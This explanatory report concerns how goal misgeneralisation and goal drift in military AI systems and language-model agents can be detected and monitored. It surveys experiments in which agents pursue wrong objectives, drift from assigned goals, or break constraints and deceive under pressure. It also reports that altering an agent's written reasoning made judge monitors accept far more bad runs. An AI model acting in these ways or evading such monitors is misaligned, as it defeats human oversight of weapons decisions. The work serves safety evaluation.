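In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained beside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The agent did more harm by competently following the wrong partner than by getting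 stuck, and the same would probably be true of an armed aircraft that had learned to follow its leader instead of carrying out the mission.

A longer mission alone can expose the wrong objective. In another experiment, an agent collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. An aircraft trained only on short flights against active air defences might likewise behave differently once those defences are gone.

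Shah and colleagues also found the effect in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They showed it ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still replied "What's 6?" These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often. None of the systems was a weapon, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect.

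### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon with the wrong objective describes a test that never took place. According to PolitiFact, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In his account, the drone attacked the operator in response to a "no-go" because training had reinforced destroying the sites.

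On 2 June the society wrote in a notice on its website that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the notice. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that an Air Force spokesperson told reporters the service had run no such simulation.

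The story is therefore not evidence about how any real drone behaves. It would also be a poor example of goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was badly designed and made destroying a site worth more than obeying the operator. Shah and colleagues call the result of this kind of flaw specification gaming. Their agents learned the wrong objective even though the feedback in training was correct, so checking the reward would not have revealed the problem.

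### Predicting the objective from the training

More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined which objective a given course of training will produce. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

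The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If the same holds for larger systems, an aircraft trained against tanks and later retrained against launchers might keep some preference for tanks, which a test using only launchers would not show.

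It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young can predict an agent's preferences from its training history, but only within their own mazes.

Changing the training objective may help too. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so rare cases have little effect. If one training mission in 1,000 includes a cold launcher, an aircraft that always ignores it loses only 0.1% of the missions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises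 the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. The method also covers only cases that the training environment can generate.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as a monitor

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a system's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and produces the behaviour. To use it as a monitor, engineers would first model the situations the aircraft can meet, its possible actions and their consequences. They would then record its choices and calculate how well each candidate reward explains them. The monitor would raise an alarm when some other reward explained the choices much better than the assigned one.

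The calculation needs an assumption about how reward leads to action. A common one is that better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b))

Here R(a) is the reward for action a, the sum covers all available actions, and β measures how reliably the system picks the action with the highest reward. Suppose the aircraft attacks a warm truck when it could have attacked a cold launcher. The heat objective assigns 1 to the truck and 0 to the launcher, and the launcher objective does the reverse. If β is 3, this choice is 20 times as likely under the heat objective as under the launcher objective. If β is 0.5, it is only 1.6 times as likely. The attack is therefore strong evidence of a wrong objective only if the observer assumes the aircraft rarely makes mistakes.

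In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a more basic problem. They described all the rewards for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal, and found that there are generally too many to tell which one the system is pursuing. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action is then equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the aircraft should do. An observer can resolve some of the rest by watching a perfectly rational system in enough different environments. For example, an environment with a cold launcher would separate the launcher objective from the heat objective.

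Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a third kind of ambiguity remains if the system may be irrational. They split a policy π into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour:

π = p(R)

Any policy is consistent with any reward, because one can define a planner (a procedure that turns a reward into a policy) that produces that policy whatever the reward is. An aircraft that attacks aid convoys might therefore be competently pursuing convoys, pursuing launchers with a planner that fails in a very particular way, or trying to protect convoys and always choosing the worst means. All three descriptions match everything it has done and will do, so observing more of its behaviour cannot show which is correct.

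Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour doesn't reliably identify its objective. Some absurd explanations, such as a reward of zero paired with a planner that ignores reward, are simpler than the sensible one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with the opposite objective. Observers therefore need assumptions about rationality or reward that they can't get from behaviour alone.

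Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that try to learn what people want, where the split between reward and planner matters a great deal. The split matters less when deciding whether to ground an aircraft that attacks convoys, since all three explanations predict more attacks. It becomes important when engineers try to repair the aircraft. A better planner will fix the problem if the planner is at fault, but will make the aircraft more dangerous if its objective is to attack convoys.

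### Extra assumptions and better tests

One reply is to supply the missing assumptions. If engineers wrote the weapon's planner, p is known, which removes much of the ambiguity, but p isn't known for a learned planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, resolve the ambiguity for systems with entropy regularisation, which rewards a system for keeping its choices somewhat random. The frequency of each choice then carries information about the size of the rewards. If β is known to be 1 and the aircraft chooses the launcher over the truck 73% of the time, the launcher must be worth 1 more. Measuring that percentage requires repeating the same choice many times, which is possible on a test range but not in combat.

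Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the assumptions under which behaviour can in principle identify an objective. The system must see its whole environment, maximise its reward perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A weapon in combat wouldn't meet them either.

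Testers can still design scenes in which particular objectives would lead to different actions. The uncrewed aircraft could fly through these scenes unarmed, with a simulated weapon release. The table also includes the objective from the first section's example, attacking columns of vehicles.

| Test scene | If it pursues launchers | If it pursues heat | If it pursues columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm launchers in a column | Attack | Attack | Attack |
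| Cold launcher alone | Attack | Fly on | Fly on |
| Lone truck with a heater that copies the signature | Fly on | Attack | Fly on |
| Cold grain trucks in a column | Fly on | Fly on | Attack |

The case in the top row resembles the training missions, and repeating it any number of times would not show which objective the aircraft pursues. The cases in the other three rows would show this if the aircraft behaves consistently and its classifier works.

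A well-designed test can reveal preferences that a system's success rate doesn't show. Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, to navigate a grid to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. Ties like this are sensitive tests because even a weak preference can decide the outcome.

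The number of possible scenes doubles with each feature that can be present or absent. If the training launchers were all warm, moving, green, on a road and in a column, those five features give 32 combinations, or 64 if testers also try each one with other vehicles. Testers can run fewer scenes by changing one feature at a time, or by using scores like Brown and Young's to predict the results in the scenes they skip. They can't test a feature if nobody noticed that it was constant in training. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many of these, and give the absence of a major world war as an example.

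A counterfactual test changes one feature of a recorded scene and reruns the decision. Engineers could take the images from a real attack, remove the heat from the launcher and see whether the aircraft would still attack. They can do this after every flight, without having to find a cold launcher. But the edited image may look unnatural, so a changed decision could be a reaction to the editing. Editing another vehicle in the same way would help check for this.

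The same idea can also work as a safeguard in flight. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping several functions that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when their outputs differ. The uncrewed aircraft could hold fire unless an attack would satisfy both the launcher and heat objectives. It would never attack a cold launcher, however, and with dozens of candidate objectives it might hardly ever attack. The safeguard also would not protect against an objective that engineers had left out.

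### Looking for the objective inside the network

Internal monitors might get around some of these limits by reading the objective from a network's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that engineers train to predict some property from those activations. A linear probe calculates

φ(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers it learns from labelled examples. The property might be the position of the target or the next step in a plan.

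In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model with 32 billion parameters lists of two to four tasks, such as checking for palindromes, and looked for a signal of the task it would do next. They found it in 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They then fed the signal into a separate run of the same model, which described it in words. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before a task's code began, the description matched that task more than 90% of the time. Transplanting the signal into a program in another language made the model write the same operation there in up to 96% of cases, which shows that the signal influences what the model does.

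It is much less clear that this would expose a wrong objective. The tasks were written in the prompt, so the researchers knew what to look for. When the model had to work out an unstated rule from examples, the descriptions were right only 36.2% of the time on average across 39 kinds of rule. For a related model that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned, the paper gives examples but no success rate. The model also does not depend only on the monitored heads. Its performance stayed largely intact when the researchers cut off the 122 heads from the task, and fell sharply only when they cut off 250.

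The probe also detects only the next step, not the reason for it. An aircraft that pursues launchers and one that pursues heat would both plan to "attack the vehicle ahead" when they met a warm launcher, so a probe could identify that step perfectly and still not distinguish them. Bayes' rule also limits a probe for the objective itself, because engineers have to train it on examples. If every launcher in those examples was warm, the probe may learn to detect heat.

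*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for probes on robots that use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and instructions into movements. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it under the conditions it trained on. A probe trained only on a robot reaching for a red mug might pass this test by always reporting where the mug is. The property is strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without retraining, when researchers change the scene. They can then shift the activations along w and check whether the robot's actions change accordingly. If the actions don't change, the network may contain the information without using it. Any probe on a weapon should have to pass both the changed-scene test and the activation test.

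Even a network's own estimate of value can be misleading about its objective. The CoinRun agent was trained with a critic, a component that estimated how good each situation was. The critic gave the highest values to situations beside the end wall, but the agent ran through the wall when it could. A monitor that relied on the critic would have reported an objective that the agent didn't pursue.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether networks contain goals that a probe could find. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier failed, and they argue that a goal has no unique signature because many different networks can carry it out. This is limited evidence against monitoring, because the classifier had to compare the weights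 of different networks, whereas a monitor follows the activations of one.

Most of the positive results come from small models in simple settings. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) identified the current sub-goal from a six-layer network in a grid world about half the time. In GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues found a rough internal map of the grid, but reasoning shifted the model's activations from the map towards the next move, so a probe's results depend on when the activations are sampled. Both models are far smaller than Gopher was in 2022. The closest work to a weapon may be *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which probes driving software for its plans and its predictions about nearby vehicles, but a driving planner's goals are less open to dispute than a target's identity.

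For now, a probe may be most useful when it finds no sign that a system represents its intended target. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. When the requests depended on the agent's internal state, they came only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin. Before the uncrewed aircraft flies, engineers could check whether its flight planner represents launchers. If they hold heat constant and no probe finds a signal that distinguishes launchers from other vehicles, the planner probably isn't pursuing launchers, though a weak probe could miss such a signal.

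## How can a change of objective be detected in language-model agents?

Unlike a learned flight planner, whose objective nobody can read directly, an agent built on a language model usually receives its objective as written instructions, so an observer knows what it is supposed to pursue. But the agent also works from new text, including messages, search results and its own notes, which can gradually move its behaviour away from the instructions. This is called goal drift.

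### Agents in military headquarters

The Pentagon's main example is Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan military data for commanders. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from June 2026, says the network will provide options "within seconds". It also states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Agent Network is therefore not itself a weapon.

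The project's work is still close to the use of weapons. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that leads it, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If an agent's objective drifts, a commander may receive a clear, well-argued list of options that serves the wrong objective.

Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents that The Intercept uncovered about an Army programme for agents that attack computer systems. The agents "must operate with minimal human oversight" and should report back as little as possible, which would leave a monitor at headquarters with very little to examine. It isn't known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

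Even ordinary agents may be hard to track once there are many of them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that defence staff can already build their own agents. A defence intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

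### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. (A version later appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.) The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each simulated three-month step, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell.

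The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one that suited low emissions and one that suited high profits, so each purchase showed which goal it served. In some runs the agent also received emails and news articles favouring the other goal, though none of them told it to change its goal. The drift score for purchases was

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its assigned goal in a baseline run without pressure, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. An agent that invested 80% correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

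The team tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the assigned goal was profit and the instruction simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two models generally considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the assigned goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

A score slightly above zero doesn't necessarily indicate drift, because Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging, so random variation can only raise the result. If the shares in the two runs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that never drifted would still average about 0.06. Random variation can't explain the scores cited above, but it matters when interpreting the small ones.

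A more forceful instruction, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced the drift in every case. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a commander could rarely use it in that form, because an agent that ignored everything except its original instruction would also ignore good reasons to change its priorities.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, without any emails or articles pushing it to drift.

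The agents drifted more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. In the runs without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no wrong stocks but kept more of the old ones as the temporary phase got longer. A military agent might similarly finish a search for air defences and return to looking for rocket launchers, but leave half its drones watching the air defences. A monitor that recorded only new commands would miss this, so it should also list the tasks the agent has left running.

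Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so text length was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past responses with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense responses. This suggests that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the risk is greatest when an agent's task changes after a long stretch of repetitive work.

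These experiments show that drift can happen, but their numbers are of little use for estimating drift in a current military agent, because they come from one simulated fund, two directly opposed goals and unusually persistent pressure. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because much of it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Richard and colleagues' review of military testing cites a 2026 journal article by Hung and colleagues on groups of medical agents as evidence that long deliberation can also cause drift. In a 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, which the review also cites, many leading models broke constraints or behaved deceptively when pressured to achieve an outcome, and newer generations of models were not reliably safer. A broken constraint doesn't necessarily indicate a changed objective, because an agent may break a rule to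 achieve its assigned goal.

In a 2025 preprint, Rana and colleagues tested the opposite ability, following a user who changes the goal halfway through a conversation. Agents could succeed often overall and still adapt slowly or repeat work unnecessarily. A military agent needs both abilities, and a test that rewards only persistence would give a good score to an agent that ignored new orders. None of these studies tested agents in military use.

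### What military tests assume

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test from the descriptions of the practices. One is that the system's objective is stable, meaning that testers choose the objective they will judge the system against and the system keeps it throughout its operation.

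This is reasonable for a gun that follows fixed rules, but doubtful for an agent that divides a broad order into smaller goals and revises them as the situation changes. Such an agent can also change without a software update, because its memory grows. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent hands over its inferences along with observations, without marking which is which. Its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts the navy to test it again.

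The review is a preprint and covers only public documents. Its argument that agents weaken these assumptions is mostly inferred from how agents and tests work, rather than from testing agents in service. But research on agents in general has a similar gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and placed 105 under behavioural evaluation but only 14 under temporal validity, which concerns whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

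Richard and colleagues propose replacing the assumption of stability with three narrower claims that a military could try to support with evidence:

- **Discrimination:** testers can separate a change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
- **Diagnosis:** they can trace the change to its source and judge whether it was justified.
- **Correction:** an authorised correction reaches every part of the agent that needs it before the mission suffers.

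They found candidate methods for each claim. Many of these methods come from preprints, and none has been validated in military command and control.

### Two reasons for the same output

A change in an agent's priorities is difficult to diagnose when its output doesn't show the reason. Suppose a commander orders an agent to find the rocket launchers that threaten "the crossing", meaning a bridge in the east. For two days the agent sends most of its drones to the hills near that bridge, but on the third day it sends them west.

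The agent may have read a new report that the launchers have moved west but can still reach the eastern bridge, in which case the commander would want the change. Or it may have started treating a different bridge, in the west, as "the crossing". The commander receives the same drone assignments either way, and the agent could pass a check on permitted tool calls in both cases. As with the aircraft that might be pursuing heat, the behaviour fits more than one objective.

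Richard and colleagues describe this problem for an agent that coordinates several levels of command. When the agent changes priorities at one level, it also gives new tasks to the levels below, so the ambiguity spreads. They conclude that testers have no accepted criterion for goal drift. Researchers have proposed measures such as goal persistence and drift indices, but these are at an early stage and not standardised.

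An agent could also have confused the two bridges from the start. Comparing its current behaviour with its past behaviour would then not reveal the mistake, as with the aircraft that learned to attack columns. Somebody has to check separately that the agent understood the order, perhaps by asking it to mark the crossing on a map before it sets out.

### Separating drift from noise

Language-model agents can behave differently when they repeat the same task, even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. Each step also affects the next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different result. Monitoring an agent therefore requires knowing how much its behaviour varies when nothing has changed.

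Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies by running it many times on one task. They keep the model version, settings, tools and starting memory the same, and record every action. They compare each run with the combined record of the others and set a threshold for the difference that, for example, only 5 of 100 runs exceed. Different kinds of task need separate baselines, because an agent that plans a supply route will use different tools from one that searches for launchers.

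One way to compare the records is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Richard and colleagues note its use in MI9, a framework in a 2025 preprint that monitors an agent's tool use and sequences of events. If P is the baseline distribution of actions, Q is the latest one and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy in bits. This is the formula for disagreement in an ensemble of two networks, applied to actions instead of labels. It gives 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

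Suppose the launcher-hunting agent has three possible actions:

| Action | Baseline, P | Latest run, Q | Average, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search reports | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Direct a sensor | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Draft a strike option | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The entropies of P, Q and M are 1.485, 1.571 and 1.571 bits, so the divergence is 1.571 − ½(1.485 + 1.571), or about 0.043 bits.

How unusual that divergence is depends on the length of the run. If the baseline is well established and each action is independent of the last, a run of 20 actions would diverge this much by chance roughly one time in ten, and a run of 100 actions almost never would. But an agent's actions aren't independent, so testers should set the threshold using the repeated runs.

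The calculation above also ignores the order of actions. Suppose the agent used to search for a report, check its source and then draft an option, but now drafts the option before checking the source. Each action still makes up a third of the total, so the divergence is zero. If the monitor counts pairs of consecutive actions instead, the old and new runs have no pair in common, so the divergence is 1. Counting pairs requires much more data, because an agent with 30 tools has 900 possible pairs.

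Ordinary variation can hide real effects, even in published research. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint which found that 7 of 10 recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A divergence above the threshold shows only that behaviour has changed. The agent that followed the new report and the agent that confused the bridges would get the same score if they took the same actions.

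### When the baseline moves too

Conditions change during a war, so a baseline from the first week may soon be out of date. Some monitors therefore update their baseline automatically. A 2025 preprint by Shukla reports that adaptive monitoring detected anomalies, including goal drift, faster than fixed thresholds did. The disadvantage of updating the baseline is that slow drift can become part of it.

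Suppose the agent spends 20% of its actions on drafting strike options, and this share rises by one percentage point a week. The monitor raises an alarm when the share is at least five points above the average of the previous four weeks. The share is never more than 2.5 points above that average, so the alarm never sounds. After 20 weeks the share has doubled to 40%, the change shown in the table above. A monitor with a fixed baseline of 20% would have raised an alarm in week five.

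The fixed baseline would also keep raising alarms if the increase were justified, for instance if the brigade had moved closer to the enemy. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a validated fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one and using the adaptive one only to detect sudden changes. This seems right, provided that a person has to approve any change to the fixed baseline. Otherwise the staff may reset it whenever the alarms become annoying.

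### Finding the cause

After an alarm, investigators can start with the agent's logs, tracing what it did and which memories, documents and tools it used. In the example of the two bridges, the log might show that the agent opened a new report about the west shortly before it moved the drones, and that it retrieved one of its own notes, which identified "the crossing" as the western bridge. Investigators can't tell from the log whether the report or the note caused the change.

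Replay can help to separate them. During the original run, the system records every response that the agent receives from the model, its tools and its data sources. Engineers can then rerun the task with the recorded tool and data responses, changing one item at a time and letting the model decide again. They need several runs for each change because the model's choices vary. With invented figures, the results might be:

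| What engineers remove before the replay | Runs that send the drones west |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| The new report | 17 of 20 |
| The note about the western bridge | 3 of 20 |

Removing the report makes almost no difference, while removing the note nearly eliminates the change, so the note is the likely cause. The engineers have not shown that the note is wrong, because only someone who knows which bridge the commander meant can decide that.

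Richard and colleagues call controlled changes to an agent's memory "state fuzzing". Engineers alter what the agent remembers but keep its tools and surroundings the same, and include a version with no memory for comparison. In a 2026 preprint, Dabas and colleagues used such a comparison to show that accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour.

Testing one note at a time can miss the cause if two notes contain the same mistake about the bridge, because removing either one may change nothing. Testing pairs would catch this, but ten notes make 45 pairs, and running each pair 20 times would take 900 replays. A record of where each note came from would narrow the search, but agents have to create it when they write the note, and Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely do.

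Replay is also limited when the agent departs from the recorded run. If it requests images from a drone that it ignored the first time, the recording will not contain them. Engineers can supply simulated images, but the test then depends on the simulation. A successful replay shows that engineers can reproduce the recorded run, but it does not show that the agent will behave the same way in the field.

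### Correcting the agent in time

Deleting the mistaken note may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied it into a daily summary, passed it to another agent and built a drone schedule on it. Restoring the memory from before the mistake would remove all of these, but also everything useful the agent had learned since. Some proposed systems record which memories came from which others, so that engineers can repair only the affected ones. Even then, an agent may act on an old copy before the correction reaches it.

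Time is a particular problem for agents that produce options within seconds. If one replay takes three minutes, running the 60 replays in the table one after another would take three hours. Running them in parallel would be much faster but need far more computing power, which a field headquarters may not have. Withholding the agent's recommendations on the disputed subject until the engineers finish would be safer, but the headquarters would have to work without them during that time.

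Another method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was at certification, with the same model, settings and starting memory. At intervals, the copy processes a sample of the live inputs, and engineers compare its choices with those of the agent in service. This avoids a moving baseline, because the copy doesn't accumulate new memories from one check to the next.

A difference in behaviour between the agent in service and the copy saved at certification does not prove that the agent's objective has drifted. The agent in service should behave differently if it has learned something useful, and the copy won't have orders issued after certification unless engineers include them in the sample. Both agents also vary from run to run, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

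Agreement can be misleading too. If the original agent learned the wrong objective in training, the copy has the same fault and will agree with it. The agent in service also chooses much of its own information, so if it has stopped looking at the eastern hills, the live inputs will contain nothing about them and the copy may reach the same conclusion. Engineers could reduce this problem by giving the copy some information that the agent in service didn't request.

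### Reading the agent's written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate reasoning before they act. If the developer provides access, an external monitor can read this text and may learn why the agent changed its priorities. In the example of the two bridges, the reasoning might mention either the new report or the western bridge, and reading it would be much quicker than running 60 replays.

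What an agent writes about its goals may not describe what actually drove its decisions, which is partly why Arike and colleagues measured agents' purchases. When they asked the agents to state their goals at the end of a run, the answers matched the measured drift well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Asking is therefore a useful and very easy way to check for accidental drift, but they didn't test whether it would work on an agent that was hiding its objective.

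People can't read everything a fast agent writes, so the monitor is often another language model acting as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge performed well across all types of task in the first benchmark where experts labelled agents' runs. Judges could also change their verdicts when testers reworded the instructions but kept the same meaning. In a 2026 preprint by Khalifa and colleagues, changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised the share of bad runs that judges accepted by up to 90%.

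Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system. Written reasoning is most useful where the monitor can check it against the log. If the agent writes that a new report led it to move the drones, the monitor can confirm that the report exists and mentions launchers in the west, and that the agent opened it before changing its plan.

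## How can a monitor itself be tested?

Any monitor can miss a problem, as a judge model does when it accepts a bad run, or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Testers need to know how often each failure happens and whether the alarms prevent any harm.

### Scoring the alarms

Testers count how many unacceptable cases a monitor misses and how many acceptable ones it rejects. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which a network looked for the runway in 2,212 synthetic images and got about 447 of them wrong. Three monitors together missed about 232 of those errors, a missed detection rate of 52%. They also rejected about 688 of the 1,765 images that the network had handled correctly, a false alarm rate of 39%. The paper concludes that systems with monitors like these are still available too little of the time for safety-critical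 use.

A monitor's rate of missed errors means little without its rate of false alarms, and vice versa. When the researchers added light noise to the images, one monitor missed none of the network's errors, but only because it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network still got right.

Both rates also depend on the alarm threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unacceptable cases detected against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The area is 0.5 for a monitor that does no better than chance and 1 for a monitor that separates the two groups perfectly.

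The area is convenient for comparing monitors, but it also reflects performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose monitor A gives 60% of shifted images a higher score than any ordinary image, and can't distinguish the other 40% from ordinary ones. Monitor B ranks all the shifted images evenly among the highest-scoring 40% of ordinary images. Both have an area of 0.80. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 1%, A detects about 60% of the shifted images and B only 2.5%.

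A high area can also mislead, because a monitor that detects unfamiliar images well may still miss some of the classifier's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which would have an area of 1. In most of their 54 test scenarios, it let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. They then compared six real monitors and found that testing how well each detected unfamiliar images did not reliably show which was best at catching errors.

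Detection delay is the time between a change in conditions and the alarm. The cumulative sum monitor described earlier, with the higher threshold and one frame every three seconds, would take about 48 seconds to raise the alarm. That is quick enough for a lens that gets dirty over half an hour, but too slow if the uncrewed aircraft flies into dust and releases a weapon 20 seconds later. An average delay also leaves out changes that the monitor never detects. Testers should therefore report how often the alarm comes in time to act.

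### From alarms to harm avoided

A monitor can have low error rates and a large area under the ROC curve without preventing any harm. Suppose the aircraft's classifier mislabels 50 vehicles, taking 45 launchers for something else and five grain trucks for launchers. A monitor that flags all 45 launchers and none of the trucks catches 90% of the errors, and its area under the curve could be 0.95. But the aircraft would have flown past those launchers anyway, and it still attacks all five trucks.

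*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare a system with and without its monitor. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the loss of mission performance. Testers have to state how each prediction affects safety and the mission, which reveals assumptions that an error count would hide.

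The researchers tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the camera image was disturbed, for example by smoke or sun flare. An alarm from the monitor triggered emergency braking. Measured per image, the monitor did well, catching about three-quarters of the detector's errors and raising false alarms on only 6.5% of the images. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and because the car stayed stopped after the first alarm, driving time fell by 80%. The sample was small, with accidents in only about eight runs (15%). The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which probably made the monitor look more useful than it would be on a road.

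In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones but removed only about a third of the overall hazard. Its false alarms were dangerous too, because rejecting a safe zone could leave the drone with no other safe place to land.

Testers could evaluate a weapon's monitor by running the same simulated missions with and without it. Ferreira and colleagues describe such paired runs as a way to count the failures avoided and the unnecessary interventions. For the aircraft, the results would include how many wrongful and lawful attacks the monitor prevented. Someone also has to decide how to weigh these against each other, since a launcher that escapes because an attack was prevented may fire on a town the next day. This is a military and legal judgement that a single score would hide.

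### Deriving requirements from hazards

Testers also need to know what the monitor is supposed to detect. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) object that engineers often monitor whatever data are available or rely on judgement alone. Their method starts from the assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers ask what could make each claim in the case false during operation, then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a response.

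Their example is a self-driving car. Applied to the uncrewed aircraft, with similar triggers, the method might produce this table:

| Claim in the assurance case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds launchers as well as it did in tests | Misses on unarmed flights over known vehicles | 10% more misses than in the tests |
| The test images represent the area of use | Brightness and colours of incoming images | Images outside the range of the test set |
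| The camera is accurate | Time since calibration | More than six months |
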